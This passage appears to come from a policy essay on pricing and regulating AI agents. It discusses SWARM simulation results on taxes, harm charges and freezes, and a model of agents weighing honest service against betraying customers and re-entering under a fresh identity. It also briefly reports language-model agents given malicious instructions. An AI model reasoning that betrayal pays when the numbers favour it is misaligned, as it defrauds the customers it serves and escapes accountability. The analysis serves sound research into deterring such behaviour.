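| Freeze threshold | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| Chance of audit | 0% | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Share of harm each agent pays (ρ) | 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 |
| | 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.3 |
| | 1 | 0.315 | −67.5 |

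A 30% transaction tax on its own cut welfare by 47% and slightly increased toxicity. It applied to good and bad interactions alike, so it gave agents no particular reason to avoid the bad ones. Aiersilan and Savitt call the lost welfare a pure deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains what the agents lose. This probably overstates the loss, because the payoff formula subtracts the tax from the agents without crediting it to anyone, whereas a real government or platform could spend the money.

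The freeze did improve safety. Tightening its threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity by 8%, but also lowered welfare by 26%. Tightening it further to 0.20 made both worse.

Charging agents for harm took welfare from +262 to −67, while toxicity stayed the same to four decimal places. Welfare fell below zero partly because the same harm was charged twice. At a toxicity of 0.315, the average interaction has a surplus of 1.055 and does 0.63 of harm. When ρ, the share of the harm each agent pays, is 1, the two agents together pay 1.26, which exceeds the surplus. At ρ = 0.5 they pay for the harm once, and welfare is still +97. The starting figure of 262 excludes harm to others, so the drop from 262 to 97 is harm that was already happening and that the agents now have to pay for.

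Toxicity also could not have fallen much. Honest agents in SWARM have an average *p* of 0.742, so a market of only honest agents would still have a toxicity of about 0.26.

### Scripted agents and language models

The charges could hardly affect toxicity, because most of SWARM's agents follow fixed scripts. An honest agent draws its progress on each task from the same distribution whatever the tax, and an adversarial agent keeps doing harm even at a loss. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents treat taxes as accounting penalties and don't change their strategies in response. People do respond to charges, as domain tasters did when ICANN began charging for deletions. A freeze can work even on a scripted agent, because it prevents the agent from acting.

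In a companion simulation, the threshold for accepting interactions could adapt. With ρ = 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold. Charging for harm can therefore help if agents can refuse harmful interactions.

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran SWARM with language models. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as scripted ones but earned similar payoffs. Two Claude 3.5 models received malicious instructions in 54 episodes, and none of 19 statistical comparisons was significant. GPT-4o Mini, placed in a market with deceptive agents, rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. These runs show that SWARM can score the behaviour of language models, but they didn't measure how the models respond to a tax or a charge for harm. The tests were small, and the models are now old.

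### When betraying customers pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) assumes an agent that, unlike a scripted one, always calculates what pays best. The agent's reputation brings in a certain amount of business each period. It can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take their money, forfeit its deposit and start again under a new identity with much less business.

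The comparison is simplest when reputations change very slowly and a new identity costs nothing. An agent that betrays its customers once will then do so every period, and the two choices are worth

honesty = (*f* − *aκ*) × *v* ÷ (1 − β)

betrayal = (*θ* − *κ*) × *v* + β × (*θ* − *κ*) × *v*₀ ÷ (1 − β)

Here *v* is the agent's business per period and *v*₀ is its business under a new identity. The fee is a fraction *f* of the business, a betrayal takes a fraction *θ*, and the deposit is a fraction *κ*. Tying up a dollar of deposit costs *a* per period, and β is today's value of a dollar next period.

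Suppose the fee is 10%, a betrayal takes everything, a new identity brings in $10 per period, and β is 0.95. With no deposit, an agent with $1,000 of business can earn $100 per period honestly, which is worth $2,000 in total. Betrayal is worth $1,190, with $1,000 now and $190 later. An agent with only $150 of business gains more by betraying, which is worth $340, than by staying honest, which is worth $300. The table shows what happens when a platform requires a 40% deposit.

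| Business per period | No deposit | 40% deposit, costing 2.5% per period | 40% deposit, costing 7.5% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Honesty worth $810 more | Honesty worth $1,086 more | Honesty worth $686 more |
| $150 | Betrayal worth $40 more | Honesty worth $66 more | Honesty worth $6 more |

The deposit makes the smaller agent honest in both cases. For the larger agent, an expensive deposit makes betrayal more tempting than it would be with no deposit. Its $400 deposit costs $30 a period at 7.5%, or $600 over the agent's lifetime, so staying honest and keeping the deposit in place costs more than betraying and losing it.

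In general, a larger deposit always reduces the temptation if *a* is less than 1 − β, which is 5% here. If *a* is greater, a larger deposit increases the temptation for any agent whose business exceeds

β × *v*₀ ÷ (*a* − (1 − β))

or $380 in the example at 7.5%. Even then, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never turns an honest agent dishonest in this simple case. The proof assumes that tying up the deposit always costs less than the fee brings in. They leave open what happens with more expensive deposits, which could make honest work unprofitable.

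They also find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into quality. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that deters betrayal, and suggest that paying interest on it would reduce the cost to honest agents.

Tying agents to people may work better than requiring a deposit. If a banned operator couldn't return under a new name, the agent with $150 of business would earn $300 by staying honest and $150 from a single betrayal, so it would stay honest without a deposit. A personhood credential could make the ban last if the operator couldn't borrow someone else's.

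A good reputation doesn't always keep an agent honest, however. If the fee were 3% instead of 10%, honesty would be worth $600 to the larger agent and betraying its customers would be worth $1,190. The agent's gain from betrayal would also grow with its reputation.

In the model, a dishonest agent always forfeits its deposit. If the platform caught only one betrayal in ten, a 40% deposit would deter about as well as a certain loss of 4%, while honest agents would still have to deposit the full 40%. The model also doesn't apply to an agent that takes customers' money because of a fault, since such an agent isn't comparing payoffs.

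### Whether a price becomes permission

A common objection to charging for harmful actions is that people treat the charge as the price of permission. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, write that firms may pay a tax and carry on as long as the activity remains profitable. They argue that this is also an advantage, because a ban may be too strong a response to an activity that has benefits as well as harms. A tax can still raise money for oversight or for the people harmed, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

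This reply is convincing for activities that society wants to reduce but not eliminate, such as crawling websites or filing long patent applications. It is much weaker for fraud. In the first invented example, a fee of 0.1 cents per message would bring the platform $100 a day, while the messages kept doing $2,000 of harm. The platform would also have a reason to let the fraud continue. Giving the victims all the fee revenue would cover only a small part of their losses. Faivre and Cen themselves point out that tax revenue doesn't automatically reach the people harmed, and that taxes may be unsuitable for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

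A charge can exist alongside a ban, though. Fraud would still be illegal if sending email cost money, just as paying a court fee doesn't entitle anyone to file false claims. But a platform or government that collects the fee might put less effort into enforcement.

### Taxes that governments have adopted

Faivre and Cen's list of AI taxes includes no charge on agents' actions. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Ohio, an electricity tariff makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Proposals in Congress include a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. The list is mostly American and doesn't cover quotas, so charges or quotas for agents may exist elsewhere.

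Taxes on electricity or computing would barely affect agents that do harm cheaply. The fraudster in the example spends $20 a day on computing, so a 10% tax would take $2 from a daily profit of $180.

The closest existing rules, such as India's order limit for trading programs and NIH's cap on grant applications, apply to software in general or to people.
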